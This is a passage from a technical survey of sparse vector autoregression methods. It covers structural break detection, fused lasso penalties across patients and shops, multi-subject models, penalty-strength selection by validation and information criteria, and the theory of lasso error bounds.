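Ignoring a change in the coefficients can create false edges. Suppose series 3 depends on series 1 with weight 0.8 in the first half of the sample and on nothing in the second. Series 1 and 2 are pure noise with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5 in the first half and zero in the second. A single regression on the whole sample gives series 1 a coefficient of about 0.37 and series 2 a coefficient of about 0.11. The edge from series 2 is false because series 2 never affects series 3, and a longer sample would not remove it.

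Safikhani and Shojaie (2018), in *Joint Structural Break Detection and Parameter Estimation in High-Dimensional Non-Stationary VAR Models*, estimate the dates of breaks in the coefficients together with the coefficients between them. The coefficients change only at a few breaks, whose number and dates are unknown. Let $B_t = (A_{1,t}, \dots, A_{p,t})$ hold all the coefficients at time $t$, and let $x_t$ be the column vector of the last $p$ values of every series.

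The first step is to rewrite the model in terms of jumps:

$$\theta_1=B_1, \qquad \theta_t=B_t-B_{t-1}\ \ (t\ge 2), \qquad B_t=\sum_{r\le t}\theta_r .$$

A break at time $t$ is now a nonzero $\theta_t$. If the effect of series 1 on series 2 in the running example fell from 0.4 to zero at period 101, $\theta_{101}$ would have a single nonzero entry of −0.4, and every other jump would be zero. Finding breaks now means selecting nonzero coefficients, but the problem is very large: with 20 series, one lag and 300 observations, there are 120,000 unknowns and 6,000 data points.

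The second step estimates the jumps by minimising

$$\frac1T\sum_t\Big\lVert y_t-\sum_{r\le t}\theta_r x_t\Big\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t\lVert\theta_t\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_t\Big\lVert\sum_{r\le t}\theta_r\Big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute entries. The first penalty limits the jumps, and the second is a lasso on the coefficients themselves. Safikhani and Shojaie set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their numerical work. The first penalty still acts as a lasso on the first segment, because $\theta_1$ is that segment's coefficient matrix.

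This fit selects too many break dates. The regressors for a jump at period 100 and a jump at period 101 differ in only one observation, so the lasso may spread one jump over several dates. Safikhani and Shojaie prove that, with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, the fit selects at least as many dates as there are breaks, with at least one close to each true break. In their first simulation, which had two breaks, it selected about 13 dates on average.

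The third step screens these candidates. For any set of $m$ dates, one fits a separate lasso VAR to each segment and adds up the squared errors, the lasso penalties and a penalty of $m\omega$ for the breaks. The best set is the one with the lowest total. Thirteen candidates form 8,192 possible sets, so Safikhani and Shojaie start with all thirteen dates and drop one at a time until no removal lowers the total. This search evaluates at most about 169 sets but may miss the best one.

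The last step re-estimates the coefficients. An estimated break date can be several periods off, which would leave observations from one regime in the segment for another. Safikhani and Shojaie therefore discard observations within a radius $R$ of each estimated break and fit a lasso to what remains of each segment. They set $R$ to ω, which is $(\log T\log k)^{3/2}$ times a constant between 0 and 1. With 300 observations and 20 series, a constant of 1 gives a radius of 71, so they would discard about 140 observations around a single break. The segment lengths in their first simulation imply a radius of about 10. They describe ω as the hardest setting to choose.

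### What the theory and the tests support

The probability that the procedure finds the right number of breaks approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the number of breaks is fixed, the error in each estimated break date is at most of order $s^2\log T\log k$, where $s$ is the total number of nonzero coefficients across all segments. The coefficient estimates also converge if every segment takes up a fixed share of the sample. The number of series can be much larger than the number of observations.

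The theory, however, requires extreme sparsity. With ω as above, $s$ must grow more slowly than $(\log T\log k)^{1/4}$, which is about 2 for 300 observations and 20 series. This condition limits the growth rate, so 2 is not a strict maximum, but 20 series that each depend on their own last value already have 20 nonzero coefficients per segment. For such systems, the simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

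Safikhani and Shojaie compared their procedure with a method by Cho and Fryzlewicz that finds break dates but does not estimate coefficients. To estimate coefficients for that method, they fitted the same lasso between the break dates it found, without discarding any observations. The table gives averages over 100 data sets, with the result for Cho and Fryzlewicz's method after the slash. The coefficient error is relative to the size of the true coefficients.

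| Series, observations | True breaks | Mean estimated dates | True coefficients found | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 300 | 100 and 200 | 100 and 198 / 105 and 193 | 100% / 100% | 0.34 / 0.41 |
| 20, 300 | 50 and 250 | 53 and 239 / 93 and 192 | 72% / 63% | 0.65 / 0.90 |
| 100, 80 | 40 | 40 / 38 | 91% / 67% | 0.64 / 0.80 |

Safikhani and Shojaie report that the procedure found every break in every run, but their criterion is lenient. In the first setting, any date in the first 150 observations counts as finding the break at 100. The mean estimated dates are more informative and show a clear advantage for the procedure when the breaks are near the ends of the sample. Safikhani and Shojaie attribute its lower coefficient error mainly to discarding observations around the breaks. However, the rival method also estimated the break dates less accurately, so the comparison cannot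 separate the two explanations.

They also applied the procedure to brain recordings from 18 places on the scalp of a patient during an epileptic seizure. They kept ten observations per second from the 228-second recordings, 2,276 in all. A neurologist had put the seizure at about 85 seconds. The procedure found eight breaks, the first at 83 seconds and the last at 162. Earlier methods that used only one of the 18 recordings had put the first break at 84 and 86 seconds, so a VAR was not necessary to detect the seizure.

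The VAR adds a graph for the period before 83 seconds and another for the period after 162 seconds. The two graphs share many edges but differ around the left temporal lobe, where the patient's epilepsy originates. A single graph for the whole recording, ignoring the breaks, is nearly fully connected.

### A faster algorithm for one equation

Giving every coefficient its own value in every period makes the computation slow. Milfont and Veiga (2025), in *Structural breaks detection and variable selection in dynamic linear regression*, reduce the problem in stages. Their model is a single regression equation, not a VAR, in which each coefficient can change at its own dates.

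The method first fits an adaptive lasso to the jumps in the coefficients over time. Wherever the estimated jump is zero, it merges the neighbouring values into one unknown. A second adaptive lasso on the reduced problem then sets irrelevant coefficients to zero. With 30 regressors and 200 observations, the first fit has 6,000 unknowns. If five coefficients take four values each and the other 25 never change, the second has only 45.

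The algorithm took about 10% as long as a standard one for the generalised lasso, a family of penalties that includes the fused lasso. Its accuracy depended on how many regressors mattered. In simulations with four regimes of 30 observations and 40 candidate regressors, the two algorithms had the same mean squared coefficient error (0.02) when two regressors mattered. When ten mattered, the error was 0.37 for the faster algorithm and 0.23 for the standard one. With 50 observations per regime, the faster algorithm was more accurate for two or five relevant regressors but still less accurate for ten. This may be because its second fit cannot separate values that the first has wrongly merged.

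### Fusing across patients or shops

The same penalty can link several systems that have the same series, such as brain recordings from different patients. Number the systems $c = 1, \dots, C$ and write $a_{ij,c}$ for the block of $p$ lag coefficients from series $j$ to series $i$ in system $c$. Jitkomut Songsiri's group fused lasso of 2015, as Manomaisaowapak and Songsiri (2021), in *Joint learning of multiple Granger causal networks via non-convex regularizations*, describe it, adds to the squared errors of all systems the penalty

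$$\lambda_1\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert a_{ij,c}\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_{c=1}^{C-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert a_{ij,c+1}-a_{ij,c}\rVert .$$

The first term is a group lasso, which removes whole edges from each system. The second makes a block of coefficients identical in two consecutive systems. This suits systems that have an order, such as stages of a disease, but the order of patients in a file is usually arbitrary. The table shows the effect on one coefficient for three patients whose least squares estimates are 0.50, 0.47 and 0.10, with a difference penalty of 0.04.

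| Differences penalised | Patient A (0.50) | Patient B (0.47) | Patient C (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, in the order A, B, C | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.14 |
| Neighbours, in the order A, C, B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| All pairs | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.18 |

Songsiri's original penalty can merge the estimates for patients A and B only if the two are next to each other in the ordering. Manomaisaowapak and Songsiri therefore penalise the differences between all pairs of systems. They also penalise a difference less if it is large in the least squares estimates, and offer a non-convex version of the penalty. In simulations with 20 series, five systems and 100 observations each, their versions recovered the graphs better than the original. They changed both which pairs are penalised and how heavily, so the simulations do not show which change helped.

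They then compared 18 boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 18 without, using scans of 116 brain regions. They pooled the scans within each group and fitted the two groups jointly, once with the fused penalty and once with a group lasso that encourages shared edges but not equal coefficients. For each fit, they listed the six edges whose importance in the network differed most between the groups. The two lists have no edge in common. The fused penalty also gave smaller differences between the groups, as expected, since it penalizes differences. Many of the listed regions are consistent with earlier research on ADHD, but the individual edges evidently depend on the choice of penalty.

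Wilms, Barbaglia and Croux (2016), in *Multi-class Vector AutoRegressive Models for Multi-store Sales Data*, fuse individual lag coefficients across all pairs of shops and add a lasso. They treat the inverse covariance matrix of the innovations in the same way, using the joint graphical lasso, which Danaher, Wang and Witten (2011) developed for data without a time dimension in *The joint graphical lasso for inverse covariance estimation across multiple classes*. In a simulation with 15 shops, ten series and 100 observations, the mean absolute coefficient error was 0.124 for least squares, 0.094 for separate sparse fits and 0.083 for the joint fit. Sparsity reduced the error more than fusing did, even though the design favoured fusing by giving all the shops the same edges and limiting the effects between series to three values (0.20, 0.25 and 0.30).

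Their real data cover prices, promotions and sales of five kinds of drink over 77 weeks in 15 shops of a Chicago supermarket chain. On average, two shops shared 76% of the effects of sales on sales, 67% of the effects of promotions and 38% of the effects of prices. The chain ran its promotions fairly uniformly but set prices by tier. Shops in the same tier shared 49% to 76% of their price effects, depending on the tier, and shops in different tiers shared 30% to 44%.

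### A common part and individual deviations

With 12 subjects, fusing all pairs means penalising 66 differences for every coefficient. An alternative is to compare each subject with a common value. Let $\beta_c$ hold all the coefficients of subject $c$, and α the common coefficients. The multi-VAR, which Fisher and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds to the squared errors the penalty

$$\lambda_0\lVert\alpha\rVert_1+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lambda_c\lVert\beta_c-\alpha\rVert_1 .$$

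Kim, Fisher and Pipiras (2026), in *Joint modeling and inference of multiple-subject high-dimensional sparse vector autoregressive models*, object that the error of every part of this estimate depends on the least sparse subject. They replace the joint penalty with a separate lasso for each subject. They then correct each estimate for the lasso's shrinkage and combine the corrected estimates $\tilde\beta_c$, one coefficient at a time, by choosing the common value that minimises

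$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\big\{(\tilde\beta_c-\alpha)^2,\ \eta^2\big\} .$$

A subject further than η from the common value adds a fixed amount to the objective, however far away it is. Suppose seven subjects have estimates of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.19, which describes none of them. With η = 0.2, the common value is 0, and the last two subjects have individual deviations of 0.60 and 0.70. A final step sets small common values and small deviations to zero.

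With $C$ subjects and $T$ observations per subject, the error of the common part is of order $\sqrt{s_0\log k^2/(CT)}$, where $s_0$ is the number of nonzero common coefficients. In theory, using 12 subjects instead of one therefore reduces this error by a factor of about 3.5. The error of each subject's deviations depends only on that subject's own sample and sparsity.

Kim and colleagues provide three tests for each coefficient. The test of significance asks whether the common value is zero, and divides its estimate by a standard error computed from the subjects within η of it. The test of homogeneity asks whether all subjects have the same coefficient, and adds up the squared differences between all pairs, each in units of its standard error. The test of nullity asks whether the coefficient is zero for every subject. It uses

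$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(\frac{\tilde\beta_c}{\text{standard error of }\tilde\beta_c}\Big)^2 ,$$

which has a chi-square distribution with $C$ degrees of freedom in large samples if all the coefficients are zero. With 12 subjects whose estimates are each 1.5 standard errors from zero, the sum is 27. This is above the 5% test's upper cut-off of 23.3, although no subject's estimate would be significant alone.

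The rule as printed also rejects when the sum is below 4.4, meaning the estimates are closer to zero than chance would suggest. The false-positive rate is still right, but half of the false positives come from sums this small, which are not evidence of an effect. The homogeneity test has the same problem. When testing many coefficients at once, Kim and colleagues adjust the cut-off to limit the expected share of false findings among the rejections.

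In simulations with 10 or 15 subjects, 10 or 20 series and about 100 or 200 observations, the new estimates were at least as accurate as those of the multi-VAR. They had very few false edges even when the subjects differed a lot, whereas the basic multi-VAR had many. An adaptive version of the multi-VAR came closer to the new method. Going from 10 to 15 subjects made no substantial difference, so the simulations do not confirm the predicted gain from adding subjects. The design also favored the new method, because at most one subject deviated from the common value of each coefficient.

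The test of significance was nearly perfect, with no false findings and high power. The other two had relatively low average power, and their share of false findings rose as the subjects differed more. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all three tests have high power.

Kim and colleagues also analysed brain scans of 12 women who were matching pictures of fearful or angry faces, with 17 brain networks and about 165 time points per person. The multi-VAR estimated a nearly complete graph for each woman, and the new method estimated much sparser ones. Sparser graphs are easier to read, but the true graphs are unknown, and Kim and colleagues did not compare forecasts.

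### When fusing misleads

A fused penalty approximates gradual change with a series of steps. If a coefficient rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over 200 periods, the fit might consist of four levels, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The fit is never more than 0.05 from the true value, so the forecasts may be good. But the three reported break dates don't correspond to real breaks, and a longer, more detailed sample would produce more of them. Methods that give more weight to nearby observations suit gradual change better. For macroeconomic data, *Dynamic Shrinkage Priors for Large Time-Varying Parameter Regressions* gives some support to the assumption of jumps. It reports that typically only some VAR coefficients change, and only at certain times, while most of the change is in the covariance of the innovations.

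The fused penalty can remove short episodes from the estimates. If the two-period example is extended to many periods, and a coefficient rises by 0.5 for $d$ periods and then returns to its old value, the penalty applies to both jumps and lowers the estimated rise by $2\lambda/d$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimated rise is 0.48 if the episode lasts 50 periods, 0.40 if it lasts ten, and zero if it lasts two.

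When the procedure finds breaks close together, there may be too little data between them to estimate a graph. Safikhani and Shojaie applied their procedure to taxi pick-ups in 39 New York zip codes, counted every 15 minutes for one day. It found breaks at 7:00, 8:15 and 10:00 a.m. and at 6:00 and 7:00 p.m., close to the rush hours. But there are only five observations between the first two breaks and four between the last two, while each equation has 39 coefficients per lag. The break times may be useful, but there are too few observations to estimate a separate graph for either of these segments.

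Fusing systems that have little in common can hide real edges and create false ones. Suppose one shop out of 15 has a coefficient of 0.5 and the others have zero. A penalty of 0.04 on every pair is enough to merge all 15 estimates at 0.033, because the exception is penalized for differing from each of the 14 other shops. The real effect almost disappears, and those 14 shops gain a false edge unless a lasso term removes it. A smaller λ would avoid this, but the same λ usually applies to every coefficient. In the supermarket data, a λ that suits the similar promotion effects may be too high for the price effects.

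The method of Kim and colleagues avoids this pull, but its theory requires at least four sevenths of the subjects, or seven out of 12, to have nearly the same value for each coefficient. If six subjects have a coefficient of 0.6 and the other six have zero, both values fit equally well as the common one, and which one the method selects depends on sampling noise. The homogeneity test can reveal such a split because it compares the subjects directly, without using the common value.

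## Computing the estimate and choosing the penalty strength

The shrinkage rules in the earlier sections give the estimate directly only when the regressors are uncorrelated. Lags of related series are usually correlated, in which case every penalty except ridge needs an iterative algorithm. These algorithms are fast, so the harder problem is choosing the penalty strength λ. The value that gives the best forecasts usually leaves too many edges in the Granger-causal graph.

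### Solving one equation at a time

The least squares loss and the lasso penalty are both sums over the VAR's $k$ equations, and no coefficient appears in two equations. A computer can therefore solve $k$ separate problems in parallel. Nicholson and colleagues split their hierarchical penalties in the same way. The likelihood loss does not split, because Ω links the errors of different equations.

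The usual algorithm for each lasso equation is coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues (2025), in *Autotune*, give a version for standardised regressors:

1. Set every coefficient to zero, so that the residuals $r_t$ equal the outcome $y_{i,t}$.
2. For regressor $j$, add its current contribution back to the residuals and compute $c_j=\frac1T\sum_t x_{j,t}\,(r_t+x_{j,t}\beta_j)$.
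3. Apply the lasso rule, $\beta_j=\operatorname{sign}(c_j)\max(|c_j|-\lambda,0)$, and update the residuals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other regressor, which completes one pass.
5. Make further passes until the coefficients barely change.

The earlier pair of near-duplicate regressors has a correlation of 0.95 and covariances with the outcome of 0.50 and 0.47. With λ = 0.08, the first update sets the first coefficient to 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42. Then $c_2$ = 0.47 − 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.071, which is below 0.08, so the second coefficient stays at zero. Another pass changes nothing, but most problems take longer. For example, with the same λ, a correlation of 0.5 and both covariances at 0.50, the first pass gives 0.42 and 0.21, the second gives 0.315 and 0.2625, and both coefficients converge to 0.28.

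For grouped penalties, Nicholson and colleagues use the proximal gradient method, which updates all the coefficients of an equation together. Let $x_t$ be the column of regressors and $h$ a step size. Each iteration first moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the squared errors fastest, and then shrinks each block $g$:

$$\tilde\beta=\beta+\frac{h}{T}\sum_t x_t\,(y_{i,t}-x_t'\beta), \qquad \beta_g=\max\Big(1-\frac{h\lambda}{\lVert\tilde\beta_g\rVert},\,0\Big)\,\tilde\beta_g .$$

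If the regressors are standardised and uncorrelated, a step of $h=1$ reaches the group lasso estimate in one iteration. Correlated regressors require smaller steps, and a safe choice is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. For the near-duplicate pair, this gives a step of 0.51. For a hierarchical penalty, the second step is the nested rule given earlier. Nicholson and colleagues also start each iteration a little beyond the last estimate, in the direction of its latest change. This reduces the upper bound on the gap to the minimum after $m$ iterations from order $1/m$ to order $1/m^2$.

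### A grid of penalty strengths

Analysts usually solve the problem for a whole grid of λ values. The grid starts at the smallest λ for which every coefficient is zero. For one lasso equation, this is

$$\lambda_{\max}=\max_j\Big|\frac1T\sum_t x_{j,t}\,y_{i,t}\Big| ,$$

because at or above this value the first pass of coordinate descent leaves every coefficient at zero. In the near-duplicate example, it is 0.50. If all equations share one λ, the grid starts at the largest of their $\lambda_{\max}$ values. It then falls by a constant ratio, so ten values from 0.50 to 0.005 are each about 60% of the one before.

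The solution for each λ serves as the starting point for the next smaller λ. This warm start saves time because neighbouring solutions are similar. The starting point affects only the speed when the penalty is convex, but with SCAD or broken adaptive ridge it can also affect which solution the algorithm finds.

Nicholson and colleagues timed the methods, including the search for λ, on their first scenario, which had 45 series, five lags and 100 observations. The lasso took 8.4 seconds, and the hierarchical penalties took between 6.5 and 17.1 seconds. The lag-weighted lasso took 154.2 seconds because it needs a search over two settings instead of one.

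Their three Bayesian VARs took 0.4, 79.5 and 348.8 seconds. The slowest also forecast worse than the lasso, with an MSFE of 0.0375 against 0.0328. But the other two forecast better than the lasso in this scenario, including the fastest, which computes its coefficients from a formula. The lasso's speed is therefore an advantage over only some Bayesian VARs.

### Validation in time order

Cross-validation chooses λ by fitting the model to part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest. The ordinary version shuffles the observations into groups, often ten, and leaves out one group at a time. In a time series, the model can then be fitted to observations that come after the ones it is tested on. If the coefficients change halfway through the sample, every shuffled fit uses data from both halves, while a real forecaster at the time of the change would have had data only from the first half.

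Shuffling is also a problem if the model has too few lags. Its errors in neighbouring periods are then correlated, so a model that overfits periods 49 and 51 may seem to predict period 50 well. Shuffling does less harm if the VAR is correct and its innovations are uncorrelated over time. *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* (2019) warns that unmodified cross-validation is not always appropriate for time series.

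Rolling validation keeps the time order. For each period $t$ from $T_1$ to $T_2-1$, one fits the model to the data up to $t$ and forecasts period $t+1$. The chosen λ minimises

$$\text{MSFE}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{k(T_2-T_1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2-1}\big(\hat y_{i,t+1}(\lambda)-y_{i,t+1}\big)^2 .$$

The observations after $T_2$ remain for comparing methods. Basu and Matteson use this scheme for 16 sales series from one supermarket, with 76 observations. They fit the initial model on the first third of the sample, choose λ on the second third, which has only about 25 dates, and test the forecasts on the last third.

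Refitting the model at every date takes a lot of computation. With 195 observations, the middle third has 65 dates, so the 168 US series and a grid of ten values would need 109,200 regressions. Dividing the sample into consecutive blocks and fitting the model once per block takes less computation. *Learning Volatility Dependence Networks in UK Equity Markets* (2026) considers ten strengths for each of three penalties, or 1,000 combinations. It uses five blocks and predicts each of the last four from all the earlier ones, which takes 4,000 fits.

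The fits in rolling validation use about half the observations on average, so the noise in each coefficient is about 1.4 times as large as in the final fit. The chosen λ therefore tends to be somewhat too large for the full sample.

### Why the best forecasts keep false edges

In an example equation with 100 standardised, uncorrelated regressors, 400 observations and an innovation variance of 1, three coefficients are 0.25 and the other 97 are zero. The lasso forecasts best with λ at about 0.079, where it almost always keeps all three nonzero coefficients, along with about 11 false ones whose true value is zero. Raising λ to 0.128 would leave only one false coefficient on average, but would increase the MSFE from 3.5% to 5.7% above the innovation variance.

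The reason is that the same λ shrinks true and false coefficients. The false ones are small after shrinkage and add little forecast error. At λ = 0.079, just over half of the extra forecast error comes from shrinking the three true coefficients and about a quarter from the false ones, so a forecaster has good reason to keep λ low. The best λ for forecasting is less well suited to estimating a graph, because in a system of 100 such equations it gives about 1,100 false coefficients and 300 true ones.

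Simulations show the same pattern. In one by Davis and colleagues, the cross-validated lasso kept about 17 coefficients instead of six. *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* notes that cross-validation typically picks small values of λ. According to *Time Series Graphical Lasso and Sparse VAR Estimation* (2021), AIC, BIC and cross-validation all tend to choose graphs that are too large. *Weighted-Lasso for Structured Network Inference from Time Course Data* (2009) rejects cross-validation for choosing a graph. It adds that penalties designed to prevent false connections are often far too conservative, and uses them only as an upper limit.

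*Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2009) recommends cross-validation for the first stage of the adaptive lasso, where the aim is good prediction, but not for choosing the final edges of the graph.

Even the adaptive lasso may leave some errors. *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) repeatedly simulated 20 series with one lag and 100 observations. The lasso often selected the same false coefficients and often missed some of the true ones. The adaptive lasso selected fewer false coefficients overall, but it did not remove enough of the frequent ones and missed largely the same true ones. A larger λ could reduce false selections but would increase the number of true coefficients missed.

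### A stricter λ and refitting

A common remedy is the one-standard-error rule, which chooses the largest λ whose validation error is within one standard error of the minimum. The resulting model is sparser but has slightly higher validation error.

How much sparser depends on how many forecasts the validation uses. In the example above, the middle third of the sample has 133 dates. If all 100 equations share one λ, the standard error is about 1.3% of the MSFE. The rule then picks a λ of about 0.115 and leaves about two false coefficients per equation. If each equation has its own λ, the standard error is about 12%, and the rule picks about 0.25. Each true coefficient then has only an even chance of staying in the model. (Both figures treat the validation fits as if they used all 400 observations.)

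Another remedy is refitting, which removes the shrinkage by re-estimating the selected coefficients with least squares. This helps if the selection is strict. At λ = 0.128, refitting cuts the extra forecast error from 5.7% to about 3%, but at λ = 0.079 it raises it from 3.5% to about 12%, because the 11 false coefficients return to their full least squares size. If the model will be refitted, it is better to run the validation on the refitted forecasts, which favour a larger λ.

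Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017), in *BigVAR*, used simulations to compare several ways of refitting and concluded that refitting generally makes forecasts worse. We would expect this from the example if the lasso's λ is chosen by ordinary forecast validation.

### Union of Intersections

Ruiz, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse, Low-bias, and Scalable Estimation of High Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, combine strict selection with refitting. Their method, the Union of Intersections, relies on bootstrap samples, which are artificial data sets drawn from the original one. To preserve most of the links between each value and its lags, they draw blocks of consecutive periods and join them together. The method then works as follows:

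1. Draw a number of bootstrap samples and fit the lasso to each, for every λ on the grid.
2. For each λ, keep only the coefficients that are nonzero in every sample, or in some required share of them. This is the intersection, and it gives one candidate support per λ.
3. Draw a new pair of bootstrap samples. Fit each candidate support to the first by least squares, and keep the fit that predicts the second best.
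4. Repeat step 3 many times and average the winning fits. A coefficient is nonzero in the average if any winner includes it, which is the union.

The intersection removes coefficients that depend on a few unusual periods. It can't remove every false coefficient, because all the bootstrap samples come from the same data, and a strong chance correlation will appear in most of them. It also removes weak true effects. If the lasso found a true coefficient in 95% of samples and the samples were independent, the coefficient would survive the intersection of 20 samples only 36% of the time.

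Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on a one-lag system with 160 series and 100 observations, in which only 160 of the 25,600 coefficients were nonzero. They used 20 bootstrap samples for the intersection and 30 pairs for the union. Across 100 data sets, the method had less bias and selected coefficients more accurately than a cross-validated lasso or a non-convex penalty similar to SCAD. It fitted the data about equally well, and its results varied less between data sets. They describe these gains in text and graphs but don't give numbers.

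The lasso in this comparison used a λ chosen for prediction, so part of the Union of Intersections' gain may come simply from stricter selection. A lasso with the one-standard-error rule would have been a fairer comparison for finding edges. In harder tests with 20 series and many weak effects, the Union of Intersections kept fewer false coefficients than the lasso but also missed more true ones.

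They also applied it to weekly share prices of 50 US companies from 2013 and 2014, where it kept 44 of 2,500 possible coefficients. They call its predictions strong, but they computed the errors on the same data they used for fitting and did not compare the method with any other. The method has several settings of its own, and Ruiz and colleagues found no defaults that work best everywhere.

### Choosing λ without validation

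Other methods need no held-out data. Sadhukhan and colleagues set λ for each equation to half of $\lambda_{\max}$ times the share of the outcome's variance that the model leaves unexplained. If 40% is unexplained, λ is a fifth of $\lambda_{\max}$. To estimate this share, they rank the regressors during coordinate descent and add them to a small least squares model until the next one fails a significance test. In their VAR simulations, this was 60 to 200 times faster than time-ordered cross-validation and more accurate. The analyst can partly control false positives by choosing the significance level.

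Information criteria are also cheap, because they need only one fit per λ. For one equation, let $\text{RSS}(\lambda)$ be the sum of squared residuals and $\hat s(\lambda)$ the number of nonzero coefficients. The Bayesian information criterion and its extended version are

$$\text{BIC}(\lambda)=\log\frac{\text{RSS}(\lambda)}{T}+\frac{\log T}{T}\,\hat s(\lambda) ,$$

$$\text{EBIC}(\lambda)=\log\frac{\text{RSS}(\lambda)}{T}+\frac{\log T+2\gamma\log(kp)}{T}\,\hat s(\lambda) ,$$

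where γ is between 0 and 1. The best λ is the one with the lowest value. With γ = 0, the two are the same.

The extra term in extended BIC accounts for the number of candidate regressors. With the 168 US series, four lags and 195 observations, BIC accepts another coefficient if it lowers the sum of squared residuals by at least 2.7%, but the best of 672 pure-noise regressors would typically lower it by about 5%. Extended BIC with γ = 0.5 raises the threshold to 5.9%.

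BIC has a further problem when an equation has more regressors than observations. As λ falls, the lasso can fit the data almost perfectly, and the logarithm of the squared residuals falls without limit. The BIC penalty, however, is at most $\log T$, because the lasso keeps at most $T$ coefficients. With 100 observations, such a fit has a lower BIC than an empty model once its squared residuals fall below 1% of the empty model's. Extended BIC has the same weakness in principle, but with 160 series, one lag and γ = 0.5, the squared residuals would have to fall below about 0.006%.

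Cubadda and colleagues show how much the choice of criterion matters. In their November 2026 simulations, they used a grid of 100 penalty values, numbered from strongest (1) to weakest (100), and recorded the median position each criterion chose.

| Method | BIC, $k\le T$ | EBIC, $k\le T$ | BIC, $k>T$ | EBIC, $k>T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 13 | 13 | 100 | 1 |
| SCAD | 20 | 17 | 99 | 16 |
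| Broken adaptive ridge | 75 | 62 | 96 | 49 |

When there were more series than observations, the lasso's median choice was the weakest penalty on the grid under BIC and the strongest under extended BIC. The same data can therefore give a very dense graph under BIC and a nearly empty one under extended BIC. Cubadda and colleagues recommend extended BIC because it avoids the weakest penalties. It suits broken adaptive ridge better than the lasso, because the median choice for broken adaptive ridge is in the middle of the grid.

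With extended BIC, the lasso can miss most of the true coefficients when the sample is short. In a simulation where each series depended on its own last value and that of one other series, the lasso with 50 observations found only 27% of the true coefficients in a system of 80 series and 14% in a system of 320. It selected almost no false ones, so the few edges in such a graph are fairly reliable, but a missing edge is very weak evidence that there is no Granger-causal link. With 100 observations, it found 67% and 54% of the true coefficients, and with 500 it found practically all of them.

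## When the lasso finds the right edges

The lasso can forecast well and still estimate the wrong graph. For a sparse VAR, good forecasts are easier to achieve than accurate coefficient estimates. The hardest goal is finding the exact support, which means keeping every nonzero coefficient and dropping every zero one.

Kock and Callot show the gap between these goals in *Oracle Inequalities for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*. They simulated 100 series, each depending only on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.5, and fitted each method to 500 observations. The table shows the root mean squared forecast error, the root of the total squared error in all 10,000 coefficients, and the average number of coefficients kept. Even a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have a forecast error of 0.100.

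| Method | Forecast error | Coefficient error | Coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the true support | 0.100 | 0.39 | 100 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.101 | 0.81 | 134 |
| Lasso | 0.101 | 1.26 | 135 |
| Least squares on everything | 0.113 | 4.98 | 10,000 |

The lasso's forecasts were almost as accurate as those from least squares on the true support, but its coefficient error was more than three times as large, and it kept about 35 false coefficients along with the 100 true ones. Neither version of the lasso found the exact support in even 1% of the runs.

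### Why the error stays small

The argument for a single equation takes only a few steps. Let $v=\hat\beta-\beta$ be the errors in the lasso coefficients, $x_t$ the column of regressors, and $s$ the number of nonzero true coefficients. The lasso estimate minimises its objective, so it does at least as well on that objective as the true coefficients. Rearranging this gives

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t (x_t'v)^2\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_t u_{i,t}\,x_t'v+\lambda\sum_j\big(|\beta_j|-|\hat\beta_j|\big) .$$

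The left side measures how far the errors move the fitted values. The right side contains the noise that the estimate can fit and the amount by which it lowers the penalty.

The deviation condition limits the noise by requiring every sample covariance between a regressor and an innovation to be at most λ/2 in absolute value. A one-lag VAR with 30 series has 900 such covariances. With 120 observations and variances of 1, each has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and if they were independent, the largest would typically be 3.4 times that. With 300 series there would be 90,000 covariances, but the largest would be only about 4.5 times the standard deviation. This slow growth is why the lasso can cope with so many irrelevant regressors.

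Under the deviation condition, the inequality also limits the directions in which the estimate can go wrong. The absolute errors on the zero coefficients can add up to at most three times those on the nonzero ones. The restricted eigenvalue condition then requires that every error of this kind changes the fitted values noticeably:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (x_t'v)^2\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_j v_j^2\qquad\text{for some }\alpha>0 .$$

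The condition only has to hold for errors $v$ concentrated on a few coefficients. It cannot hold for every $v$ when there are more regressors than observations. Two identical regressors violate it if one of them is relevant, because raising one coefficient by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the fitted values unchanged. If their correlation is 0.95, the same change gives an α of 0.05, compared with 1 for uncorrelated regressors.

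Together, the two conditions imply

$$\sum_j v_j^2\ \le\ \frac{9\,s\,\lambda^2}{\alpha^2} .$$

The smallest λ that satisfies the deviation condition is proportional to the largest noise covariance, which is of order $\sqrt{\log(\text{number of coefficients})/T}$. The squared error is therefore of order $s\log(\text{number of coefficients})/T$.

### Basu and Michailidis's theorem

Earlier theory for VARs often assumed the restricted eigenvalue condition, or proved it only for one-lag models whose coefficient matrix shrinks the length of every column it multiplies. No VAR with more than one lag satisfies that requirement when written with its companion matrix. Basu and Michailidis proved in *Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models* that both conditions hold with high probability for every stable VAR with normal innovations, if the sample is long enough. Their restricted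 eigenvalue condition is slightly weaker than the one above, which makes the constant in the error bound larger. The squared error over the whole system is of order

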